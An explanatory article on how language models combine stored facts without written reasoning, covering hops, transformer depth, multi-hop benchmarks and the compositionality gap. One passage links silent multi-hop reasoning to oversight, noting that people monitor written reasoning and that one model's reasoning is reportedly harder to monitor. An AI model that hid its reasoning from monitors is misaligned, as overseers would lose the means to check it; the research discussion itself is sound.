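# How language models combine stored facts, with and without written reasoning

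## Stored facts, hops and bridge entities

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting what comes next, and it picks up a large number of facts as it learns to do this. Many ordinary questions are composed questions, meaning that answering them requires combining two or more separate facts. For example, the answer to "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" is Lula, because Stevie Wonder sang the song and his mother's name was Lula. Someone who knew both facts could work this out without ever having heard the song and Lula mentioned together.

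A model that correctly answers both "Who sang 'Superstition'?" and "Who is Stevie Wonder's mother?" often fails the composed question, "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", at least when it has to answer immediately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, still call this a persistent failure, and researchers measure it with the compositionality gap. Explaining why it happens requires precise terms for the parts of the question and a rough picture of how the model works.

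### Hops and how to write them down

A hop is one factual lookup, from an entity and a relation to another entity or to a value such as a number or a date. Answering "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" takes two hops. The first goes from "Superstition" and "singer" to Stevie Wonder, and the second goes from Stevie Wonder and "mother" to Lula. The song is the head entity, which is named in the question. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question. Lula is the answer entity.

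Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, the source of the "Superstition" example, treat each relation as a function from one entity to the next:

r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3

Here e1 is the head, e2 the bridge and e3 the answer, and the answer to the composed question is r2(r1(e1)), or mother(singer(Superstition)). The inner relation comes first, because the singer must be known before the mother can be looked up, even though "mother" comes before "singer" in English. The notation also assumes that a relation has one answer. This holds for "mother of" but not for "child of", since a person can have several children, so Yang and colleagues use only facts where the answer is the only one or clearly the best known.

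In longer chains, a question with k hops has k relations, k + 1 entities and k − 1 bridges, and applying the next relation to each entity gives the one after it: e(i+1) = ri(ei). (*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) numbers the head e0, so its indices are one lower.) *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses a set of questions with up to four hops, including a four-hop question that starts from magnesium. Magnesium's atomic number is 12, the 1912 Nobel Prize in Literature went to Gerhart Hauptmann, Hauptmann was born on the 15th of the month, and the element with atomic number 15 is phosphorus. The question names only magnesium and the relations, not the bridges, which are 12, Hauptmann and 15.

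The hop count describes the question and may not match the steps a model takes to answer it. "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" has two hops, but Greenblatt left questions like it out of his set because "17th US president" is such a common way of introducing Andrew Johnson that it works almost as a second name for him. A network might also, in principle, treat "mother of the singer of" as a single relation and never look up the singer. Liu and colleagues leave open which of these a given model does.

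### What a model is made of

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model then performs a long series of arithmetic operations on those vectors. Most of the numbers in that arithmetic, called the weights, are fixed once training ends. Training consists of showing the model text, checking its prediction of the next token, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve that prediction.

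Nearly all current language models are transformers. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe a transformer as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, which researchers usually call layers. Every layer has two main parts. The attention part lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, as a weighted sum in which more relevant tokens count for more. The feedforward part works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received and passes the sum on. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks the next token from those probabilities.

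A forward pass runs once through the stack of layers, from bottom to top, and produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and begins another pass.

A language model has stored the fact that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula if its weights give the token for "Lula" a high probability after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Most of this recall seems to happen in the feedforward parts of the network (many papers call them MLPs, for "multilayer perceptrons"). Each contains two grids of weights, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to a switchboard wired by training. A certain pattern in the incoming vector, say the one for "Michael" together with "Jordan", activates some of the switches, and those add associated information to the vector, such as the man's sport. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues used a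 formula to construct feedforward weights for a chosen set of facts, then changed what a transformer recalled by swapping one such part for another. This was a proof of concept, far from editing a commercial chatbot, but it is good evidence that feedforward parts can store facts.

According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), stored facts behave like one-way lookup tables, so training a model on "A is B" does little to teach it "B is A". This matters for composed questions because the two directions count as different hops. A model that can get from Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula, may fail to get from Lula to Stevie Wonder.

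The other is where a fact is stored. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the feedforward weights are the same for every token but differ from layer to layer. A fact stored only in layer 10 is therefore available at any token, but only when that token's vector passes through layer 10.

### Why an immediate answer has to fit into one pass

Suppose a model must complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the answer as the next token, so it has only one forward pass. Its lower layers must first represent "the singer of 'Superstition'" as Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, or something close to him. Only then can a later layer whose weights store the fact about his mother retrieve it. If the bridge entity forms in layer 20 and the weights for "Stevie Wonder's mother" are in layer 10, the lookup comes too late, because a standard transformer doesn't send vectors back to earlier layers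 during a pass. Experiments on the internals of real networks do find traces of the bridge entity, though the order of events is messier than in this sketch.

(An answer such as "Lula Mae Hardaway" takes several tokens and so several passes. The later ones don't help with the choice of the first token, which already commits the model to a person.)

A longer prompt doesn't remove the limit. The pass processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which gives the model more room for independent work, such as looking up two unrelated facts at once. In a chain, however, the second lookup needs the result of the first. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a standard transformer, the only route from later layers back to earlier ones is through the tokens the model writes.

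They also estimate how much step-by-step work a model can do between one written token and the next. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. For Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025, the upper bounds run from 4,490 operations for the smallest version to 11,662 for the largest. These figures can't be converted into a number of hops, so they don't establish that a model has room for even two lookups. Most of the operations are just steps in adding up long lists of numbers, and the count doesn't measure whether the right fact is in the right layer.

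What it does show is how the limit scales. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, who use slightly different counting rules, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Doubling the length of the vectors adds only four operations per layer. Since developers have made their models wider and trained them on more data without stacking many more layers, depth has grown slowly across the open models of recent years.

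Looped transformers are an exception. They send their vectors through the same layers more than once before producing a token, so they can look up a fact stored in a low layer on a later pass. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, may work this way. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would still allow a real increase over the models in between.

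### In the weights or in the prompt, at once or in writing

Two distinctions determine what a model must do to answer a composed question, and experiments that ignore either one tend to appear to contradict each other.

A stored fact is in the model's weights, while an in-context fact is in the prompt. Yang and colleagues give an in-context version of the running example. The prompt states that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula and that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, then ends with an unfinished sentence asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The model needs no stored facts about Stevie Wonder to complete it. It can match "the singer of 'Superstition'" to the second sentence, match the name it finds there to the first, and copy out "Lula". Attention does all of this well.

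Greenblatt's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how much easier it is for a model to combine facts given in the prompt than facts it has stored. When he put a table for each hop into the prompt and repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly without writing any steps. When it had to rely on stored facts, it did worse than Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which got 31% of the two-hop questions right. Greenblatt points out that comparing the tables with stored facts is uneven, because with the tables in the prompt the task is exact text matching and needs no knowledge.

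The other distinction is whether the model may write anything before it answers. In direct answering it may not, so any combining of facts has to happen inside the network, which researchers call latent composition. With written reasoning, or "chain of thought", the model first writes out intermediate steps, such as "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder." In effect, this turns the bridge entity from a pattern in the middle of the network into an in-context fact. The next pass starts from the bottom layer with the name already in the text, so the model only has to answer a one-hop question about Stevie Wonder, and it no longer matters which layer stores which fact.

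A reasoning-trained model has been trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts), to write long reasoning before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such systems have become mainstream since January 2025.

The spread of reasoning models makes direct answering harder to study, because testers now have to stop the model from reasoning. Some models have a setting for that. Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) does not, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. He concedes a small chance that the model still did some reasoning he couldn't see, which would make its scores too high. The reliability of a "direct" answer score from a recent model therefore depends partly on how well the tester prevented reasoning.

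### Why anyone minds

Even if written steps get round the problem, one reason to want a model that can combine facts without them is that it needs to store less. A model that holds the singers of a million songs and twenty facts about each of 100,000 singers stores three million facts. If it can't combine them, it needs another twenty million entries to answer the same twenty questions about a singer when given only the song, and every further hop multiplies the number again. Yang and colleagues expect that stronger internal paths between facts would lead to models that need fewer weights for the same knowledge.

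Whether a model composes facts also affects how easily developers can correct its errors. Suppose a model has the wrong singer for a song, and its developers change that one fact in the weights. If the model composes, its answers about the singer's mother and birthplace should also become correct. If it has stored those answers separately, they stay wrong until someone finds and fixes each one. Yang and colleagues cite several model-editing studies in which methods that changed single facts failed to update the facts that depended on them.

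Silent two-hop reasoning also matters for oversight. People can read what a model writes, or have software scan it for signs of trouble, but they can't simply read the vectors in the middle of a pass. A two-hop question requires about the smallest amount of step-by-step reasoning possible. If models struggle to do even that silently, they should have to write out long plans, but we can be less sure of this as they improve. Written reasoning may not stay readable either. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They don't know why, but they think a deeper network could be a large part of the cause.

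## Four kinds of composed question: bridging, comparison, intersection and arithmetic

The question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is a chain, because the model must identify the singer before it can look up the mother. Other composed questions need two facts that can be looked up independently. To answer "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?", a model needs both areas, but it can recall them in either order or at the same time. This matters when a model answers directly, because a single forward pass can do many lookups in parallel but only a few in sequence.

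*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) treats a composed question as a graph. Each step is a point, with an arrow to any later step that uses its result. In bridging questions, arrows run between lookups. In comparison, intersection and arithmetic questions, arrows run from independent lookups to an operation that combines their results.

### Lookups in a row and lookups side by side

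In a bridging question, each lookup starts from the answer to the previous one, as in r2(r1(e1)). Its graph is therefore a straight line, for example from "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder to Lula, and each further hop extends the line by one lookup.

A comparison question names two entities, a and b, and an attribute r that both have. The answer is the entity with the larger (or smaller) value, or "yes" or "no" if the question is whether r(a) = r(b). *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of France, with an area of 552,000 square kilometres, and Brazil, with 8.51 million. In the graph, an arrow runs from each lookup to the comparison. One layer could in principle retrieve both areas at once, at different tokens, and attention could then carry them to the last token for a later layer to compare. This requires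 the depth of one lookup plus one comparison. The values can be rough, so a model that puts Brazil at six million square kilometres still gets the right answer.

An intersection question asks for the entity that meets two or more conditions. With two conditions, the answer is the x for which r1(x) = c1 and r2(x) = c2. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" Many people have played for the Pirates, including John Milner, Rod Scurry and Dave Parker. At least two sportsmen have been nicknamed "The Cobra", Parker and the British boxer Carl Froch, but only Parker meets both conditions.

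The graph of an intersection looks like that of a comparison, but each lookup runs backwards, from a property to the people who have it. Models tend to recall a stored fact in only one direction, so a model may know Parker's nickname when given his name and still not get from the nickname to Parker. Its failure would then come from the lookup rather than from combining facts. The model doesn't have to list the people who meet each condition and compare the lists, though. If each condition raises the probability of every name that fits it, the name that fits both can become the most probable.

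An arithmetic question applies a calculation to values from separate lookups, for example r1(a) + r2(b). Lord Byron died at 36 and a cricket team has 11 players, so the age at which Byron died plus the number of players on a cricket team is 47. The lookups are again independent, but here the values must be exact, because an error of one in either makes the answer wrong. Adding more facts requires few extra sequential steps. A network can retrieve eight numbers in parallel and add them in pairs over three rounds, whereas an eight-hop chain takes eight lookups in a row. Small networks trained from scratch also generalise comparison to held-out facts more readily than bridging.

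Real questions often mix these kinds. "Which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Lord Byron died plus the number of players on a cricket team?" starts with the same two parallel lookups and the same addition, but the result, 47, is a bridge to a third lookup, which gives silver. In symbols, the answer is r3(r1(a) + r2(b)). The model has to finish the sum before it reaches the layers that could map 47 to silver.

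Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, give a different kind of mixed question: "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" Answering it requires finding each film's director, then each director's birth date, and comparing the dates. The answer is *Tenet*, because its director, Christopher Nolan, is the older of the two. The question needs four facts, but the two films can be handled in parallel, so only two lookups have to happen in a row. The number of facts in a question is therefore a poor measure of how hard it will be to answer in one pass.

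### How the reading tests sort their questions

Much of the vocabulary for composed questions comes from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (Ho and colleagues) and MuSiQue, three datasets built to test reading. Each question comes with Wikipedia paragraphs, some of which contain the necessary facts while the others are distractors. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), which still treats the three as standard benchmarks, lists 10 paragraphs per question in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and 20 in MuSiQue. When these paragraphs are supplied, a score shows how well a model finds and combines facts in its context, but gives little evidence of how well it combines stored facts.

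| Kind of question | HotpotQA (100 questions sorted by hand) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (all 192,606 questions) | MuSiQue (about 25,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | 42% | 49% | All, as chains or branching graphs |
| Comparison | 27% | 30% | None |
| Bridging, then comparison | No separate class | 21% | None |
| Intersection | 15% | No separate class | Only inside some branching questions |
| Arithmetic | Only inside some comparisons | No separate class | None |

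For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues paid crowd workers to write questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, then sorted a sample from the development and test sets by type. The 16% missing from the table includes questions that needed only one paragraph (6%) and questions with no answer in the text (2%). Some comparison questions involve arithmetic, such as one about whether two rock bands had the same number of members, which requires counting.

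HotpotQA also provides some evidence on intersection, though systems answer its questions from supplied text. The researchers set aside the questions that their own 2018 system answered correctly with high confidence. Intersection questions made up 32% of a sample of these easier questions and 15% of the harder ones kept for testing. One plausible reason is that a single condition is often enough to identify the right person when the system has only ten paragraphs to search.

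2WikiMultiHopQA has two types of bridging question. A "compositional" question states both relations separately ("Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"). An "inference" question expresses both in a single term, as in "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?", where the bridge entity is his mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln. Ho and colleagues produced the inference questions with 28 logical rules, such as "the father of someone's mother is that person's maternal grandfather". Inference questions are risky for testing how models combine stored facts, because a model may well have stored the name of Lincoln's maternal grandfather directly.

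MuSiQue classifies its questions, which have two to four hops, by the shape of the graph those hops form. *ConRAG* (2026) sorts the six possible graphs into three straight chains and three that branch. In a branching question, at least one lookup needs the results of two independent earlier lookups. One such question is about the number of Germans living in a former colony, identified only by its continent (the one Aruba belongs to) and its colonizer (the country that contains Prazeres). The first lookups return South America for Aruba and Portugal for Prazeres. Brazil is the place that was both in South America and under Portuguese rule, so this step is an intersection. A last lookup gives the dataset's answer of 5 million.

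These labels describe how people constructed the questions, but a reader may be able to answer them in fewer steps. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports a manual analysis of 100 bridging questions from HotpotQA, of which only 27 were judged to need more than one hop given the paragraphs supplied. In another 35, the distractors were so weak that a reader could usually find the answer by looking for the right type of thing, such as a city.

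### How easy each kind is to guess

A model that has no idea who Stevie Wonder's mother is will almost never hit on "Lula". If it has to choose between France and Brazil, it will be right half the time. Suppose a model really works out a share p of comparisons and tosses a coin for the rest. Its score is

s = p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 2s − 1

and a score of 70% means that it worked out only 40%. Even this correction assumes that the model guesses evenly, which real models don't.

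*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) leaves comparisons out of SOCRATES, its test of direct answering, because guessing is hard to rule out when there are only two possible answers. This makes the scores easier to trust, but they cover only bridging and so don't measure composition in general.

Yes/no wording can make a comparison question depend on both articles. HotpotQA points out that a reader can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the Iron Maiden article alone, while "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both. The yes/no version is no harder to guess, though, and can be easier, because two entities picked at random usually differ and "no" would be right most of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore had to balance the "yes" and "no" questions in their dataset,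 where yes/no answers make up 31.2% of the total.

Sums are much harder to guess, since the sum of an age and an atomic number can take well over a hundred values. Greenblatt also limited guessing in his chains of lookups by choosing questions with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

### Comparing facts from memory

Comparison is still a useful test if researchers control for guessing. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, did this with ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, released between 2023 and 2025 and ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They collected data on ten attributes, such as river length, building height and city population, for up to 1,000 entities each. They asked each model about every pair twelve times, using six wordings (three for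 the larger value, three for the smaller) and both orders of the names. In separate prompts they asked the model for the values, so they could tell which answer followed from its own numbers.

Comparing the models' own numerical estimates was consistently much more accurate than asking the models to choose directly. A model might give lengths for two rivers that put them in the right order, then name the shorter one when asked which was longer. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. The middle-sized models Mistral-7B (2023) and Llama3-8B (2024) gave better numbers than some much bigger models but still chose less accurately, so lack of knowledge was not what held them back.

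To find out which cues the models relied on, Lehmann and colleagues picked a subset of questions in which four cues varied independently: which entity was more famous, which came first in the prompt, which name was closer in meaning to words like "longest", and which answer the model's own numbers implied. Each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. For each cue, they divided a model's accuracy when the cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong, so a cue with no influence would score 1. The order of the names was the strongest shortcut for every model, scoring almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B (2025). Fame scored about 1.1 to 1.25, and word association slightly less. The influence of a model's own numbers grew with its size, reaching about 1.5 for the largest.

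Larger models also seem to fall back on shortcuts more sensibly. The 32-billion-weight models tended to follow their own numerical estimates when the two values were far apart, where even a rough estimate is enough to compare them. The size of the gap made almost no difference in the 1-billion-weight models. All these models are small by 2026 standards, and given the trend with size, current flagship models may not be as easily swayed by word order.

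Chan and colleagues traced how such habits arise during training. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose developers publish the training text and copies of each model saved during training. For each saved copy, they fitted a statistical model to predict its choices from each entity's number of appearances in the training text so far, position in the question, and true value. Early on, the OLMo models favoured the entity they had seen more often. Next they favoured a position, whichever entity was in it. Their choices followed the true values only later, if at all. On the areas of countries, the 32-billion-weight model reached this last stage after about 400 billion tokens of text, and the 13-billion-weight model after about a trillion. The 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models never reached it.

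In the first saved copy of the largest model, how often a name is mentioned was the best predictor of the model's answer in 15 of 18 tasks, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the *smaller* entity. Much-mentioned countries tend to be large, so the famous name is usually wrong in those 9 tasks. This suggests that the early preference for famous names is not a crude form of knowledge.

Chan and colleagues also trained much smaller models, with 163 million weights, on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with explicit comparisons. When the comparisons made up 0.01% of the mix or less, the models never learned to compare. At 0.1% they started to after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000. Evening out how often each country appeared weakened the preference for famous names and sped up the learning, so the imbalance in ordinary text is at least part of the cause. The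 method shows that a model's choices come to track the true values, but not whether the network retrieves two areas and compares them or chooses some other way.

### Adding facts from memory

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to compose facts without written reasoning. He posted two questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, about what models would be able to do by 2026. The easier one asks for uranium's atomic number plus the mathematician Euler's age at death, an arithmetic question that needs two independent lookups and a sum. The harder one asks for the name of the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the sum is also a bridge to another lookup. The rules of the easier market, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, require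 the model to be recognisable as a transformer.

Greenblatt asked newer models both questions in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (both November 2025) answered the easier one correctly in all 128 attempts. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (both May 2025) also got it right every time, as long as the prompt contained ten worked examples or repeated the question five times. On the harder question, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

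He concluded that Gao had been wrong and that both markets should resolve to "yes". This is convincing for the easier question, but for the harder one it depends on a single model and a lenient reading of the rules. Gao had specified a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. At that setting, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned before answering, which invalidated the test. At a temperature of 0.3, with Greenblatt discarding the replies that contained reasoning, it was right eight times out of eight.

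A model can answer one question correctly by chance, so Greenblatt wrote many more similar questions. In the easier set, the model must add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number, the age at which someone died, or the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. In the harder set, it must name the element whose atomic number is the sum.

| Direct answering | Sum of two facts | Element whose atomic number is the sum |
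|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, question repeated five times | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler tokens counting to 300 | 89.0% | 36.0% |

The drop between the two columns is the best evidence here that the order of steps matters more than the number of facts. These models can easily turn a number into an element when that is the only step. Greenblatt checked the single lookups used in his chains, including this one, and Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of them right. But it mostly can't make that lookup after recalling two other facts and adding them, all before writing its first word. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the harder set leaves atomic numbers out of the sum and so draws on a somewhat different mix of facts, but that seems unlikely to explain a fall from 85.7% to 7.3%.

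The prompt also affected accuracy, even on plain sums. With no worked examples, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the question appeared once and 84.7% when Greenblatt repeated it. Repetition apparently gave most of the benefit that examples would have given, and he says he doesn't know why. Filler tokens barely helped Gemini 3 Pro on plain sums, where it already scored 86.7% without them.

Greenblatt also tried longer sums, such as the age at which Lord Byron died plus the age at which Elder Paisios of Mount Athos died plus the number of symphonies Bruckner composed. Models were better at adding N facts than at following a chain of N lookups, as one would expect, since the facts in a sum can be recalled in parallel but those in a chain must be recalled in order. But the advantage was smaller than he had expected. He had thought that models might get about half of the five-fact sums right. Recalling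 many facts at once and then adding them exactly is evidently difficult too.

The wrong answers were often close. In a follow-up analysis that Greenblatt had Claude Opus run, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total on 75% of the six-fact sums, even though the median answer was 288. Its totals tended to be too low, especially on sums of three and four facts, and Greenblatt suggests it may sometimes skip a number.

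## The compositionality gap and how it is calculated

A model can miss a composed question because it never stored one of the facts, or because it stored them all and failed to combine them. Researchers use the compositionality gap to measure the failure to combine on its own. They ask the model each composed question, ask for its separate facts one at a time, and discard every question where the model gets a separate fact wrong. The gap is a fraction of what remains:

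gap = (remaining questions the model gets wrong) / (all remaining questions)

Suppose a model faces 1,000 two-hop questions. It knows both facts for 600 of them and answers 150 of those 600 correctly, so its gap is 450/600, or 75%. A larger model knows both facts for 900 and answers 225 of those correctly, so its gap is 675/900, which is also 75%. If neither model answers any of its remaining questions correctly, accuracy over all 1,000 is 15% for the smaller model and 22.5% for the larger one. Judged by accuracy alone, the larger model would seem better at combining facts, although it only knows more of them.

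The share a model gets right, 25% for both of these, is its latent composability, provided it answered directly. Accuracy is then a product:

accuracy = (share of questions whose facts the model knows) × (latent composability)

This gives 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for the smaller model and 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for the larger. Real models also get some of the discarded questions right, by luck or association, so measured accuracy is usually a little higher than the product.

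Papers use the word "gap" for different quantities. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, describe it as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy, which suggests a subtraction. Subtracting 15% from 60% gives the smaller model a gap of 45 points, and subtracting 22.5% from 90% gives the larger one 67.5 points, so the larger model now looks much worse at composing. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, plot another gap, between a model's accuracy with written reasoning and without it.

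### The GPT-3 result and what people inferred from it

Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term in their 2022 paper *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The paper also introduced self-ask, a way of prompting a model to write out and answer the sub-questions. Press's team tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family, whose largest model has 175 billion weights, on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to Yang and colleagues, who supplied the "Superstition" example, the team found that as the models grew, single-fact recall improved faster than composed answers did, so the gap did not shrink. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that the gap "does not decrease as models scale".

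Recall can improve faster than composed accuracy even if the gap shrinks. In the worked example, recall rose by 30 percentage points and composed accuracy by 7.5. If the larger model had answered 300 composed questions correctly instead of 225, recall would still have risen faster (30 points against 15), but the gap would have fallen from 75% to 67%. The argument about size therefore depends on the stronger finding that the gap held steady.

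That finding supports the conclusion that larger models recall more facts but are no better at combining them only if two further premises hold. The gap must count almost only failures to compose, and the gaps of small and large models must be comparable.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) still rely on this conclusion in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, where they cite GPT-3 to argue that their own results would hold for bigger models. They trained three networks, with 124, 354 and 774 million weights, on short biographies of invented people. All three answered 93% or 94% of single-fact questions about people who had never appeared in a composed example, but about 1% of the two-hop questions about them. The networks learned the same facts and could not have got the answers from elsewhere, so this comparison is much cleaner than the one with GPT-3. But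 the largest of them is more than 200 times smaller than the largest GPT-3, and with every two-hop score close to zero, a small benefit from size would be hard to see.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from training and is not a limit of capacity. Venuto and Venuto (2026) provide some support in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. They closed the gap in an eight-layer network trained on invented facts by changing how the training data presented single facts, without making the network bigger. This is good evidence that small size doesn't stop such networks from composing, but larger models trained on ordinary text may still benefit from their size.

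*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that the gap also narrowed with size in the newer Llama 3 models (2024), from 72% at 1 billion weights to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. These percentages pool four tasks, and only two of them use encyclopedic facts. The other two are translating a word's opposite into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

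### What counts as knowing a fact

Most researchers ask for each fact once and take a correct answer to mean that the model knows the fact. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores a model on a chain only if it correctly answers a separate question about each fact in the chain. But a model can get a fact right once and wrong when the question is worded differently. If it then fails the composed question, which words the fact in yet another way, the error counts toward the gap as a failure to compose.

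Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters on 390 questions about the dates and order of events. They counted a question only if the model answered correctly and consistently when asked for each fact in several paraphrases, and also answered each sub-question correctly on its own, worded as in the chain. The paraphrase check removed 15–44% of the questions that passed the sub-question check. Without the paraphrase check, the measured failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

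In the worked example, suppose that 100 of the smaller model's 600 "known" questions rest on facts it recalls unreliably, and that it gets all 100 composed answers wrong. Without those questions, its gap is 350/500, or 70%. Small models probably have less reliable recall than large ones, and if so, the usual test exaggerates their gaps more. Correcting for this would make size look less helpful, so unreliable recall doesn't support the idea that GPT-3's larger models were better at composing than the test showed. It could, however, explain part of the fall in the gap that Khandelwal and Pavlick measured.

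A stricter test may exclude facts that a model does know. Yu and colleagues found that three base models, which have had no training as assistants, gave stable answers to fewer than 15% of the fact probes, while the four assistant models reached 79–90%. Assistant training probably doesn't teach a model that many facts, so much of the difference more likely comes from learning to answer questions consistently and in the required format. For the base models, fewer than five questions at each chain length passed the checks, which was too few to calculate a meaningful gap.

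As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, the failures that remain after both checks give only an upper limit on the number of failures to compose, because in some cases the model may have been distracted or put its answer in the wrong format.

Three models of similar size, each with about 88–90% stable recall, differed widely on questions about the order of two events. Qwen3-8B (2025) failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 (2025) failed 9 of 19. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to how developers trained the models after the initial stage. That may be right, but the samples are tiny. A model with a true failure rate of 16% would get all 17 right about one time in twenty. Two events have only two possible orders, so DeepHermes-3's 47% failure rate is about what guessing would produce.

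### Recall failures and reversed facts

If a model can't name the singer of "Superstition", its failure to name the singer's mother is a recall failure. The gap calculation excludes this question, so the failure lowers only the model's accuracy. The model needs the missing fact, and practice at combining facts wouldn't help.

Reversed facts are easier to misclassify, since models tend to recall a fact in only one direction. For example, finding the birth year of Lula's famous son requires recalling that her son is Stevie Wonder and that he was born in 1950. A model may fail to recall the first fact even if it can answer "Who is Stevie Wonder's mother?" A tester who checks the fact with that question will record it as known and count the wrong answer as a failure to compose, when the model only failed to recall one fact in the untested direction. The tester has to ask for each fact in the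 direction that the composed question uses.

### Comparing models on the same questions

The larger model in the worked example is marked on 900 questions and the smaller one on 600. The extra 300 are about facts that the smaller model doesn't know, so they are probably more obscure, and they may well be harder to combine. Suppose that the 900 include all of the smaller model's 600. Two very different larger models could then have the same 75% gap:

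| | The 600 questions both models know | The 300 only the larger model knows | Gap on its own known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 150 right (25%) | Not counted | 75% |
| Larger model, no better at composing | 150 right (25%) | 75 right (25%) | 75% |
| Larger model, better at composing | 210 right (35%) | 15 right (5%) | 75% |

The larger model, in the last row, is clearly better than the smaller one on the questions they share, but the standard calculation hides this because it also scores the larger model on harder questions. A constant gap therefore doesn't show that composing ability stayed constant. Comparing latent composability only on questions whose facts all the models know avoids this problem.

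The mix of topics can shift in a similar way. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap for the 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model ranged from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks, and that how often the model knew the separate steps of a task didn't predict how often it could combine them. If a larger model's extra knowledge is mostly in a topic with a wide gap, its overall gap can grow even if its gap on every topic has narrowed.

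Detkov and colleagues found that open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families composed 37–64% of the two-hop chains they knew, which puts their gaps at 36–63%. These figures show that all of the models often fail to combine facts they can recall, but they are much weaker evidence about which model is best at it, because each model was scored on its own set of known chains. The same bias affects comparisons between chain lengths. A model that knows each fact with an independent probability of 80% knows both facts in 64% of two-hop chains but all six in only 26% of six-hop chains, and the long chains it knows in full will tend to be about famous things.

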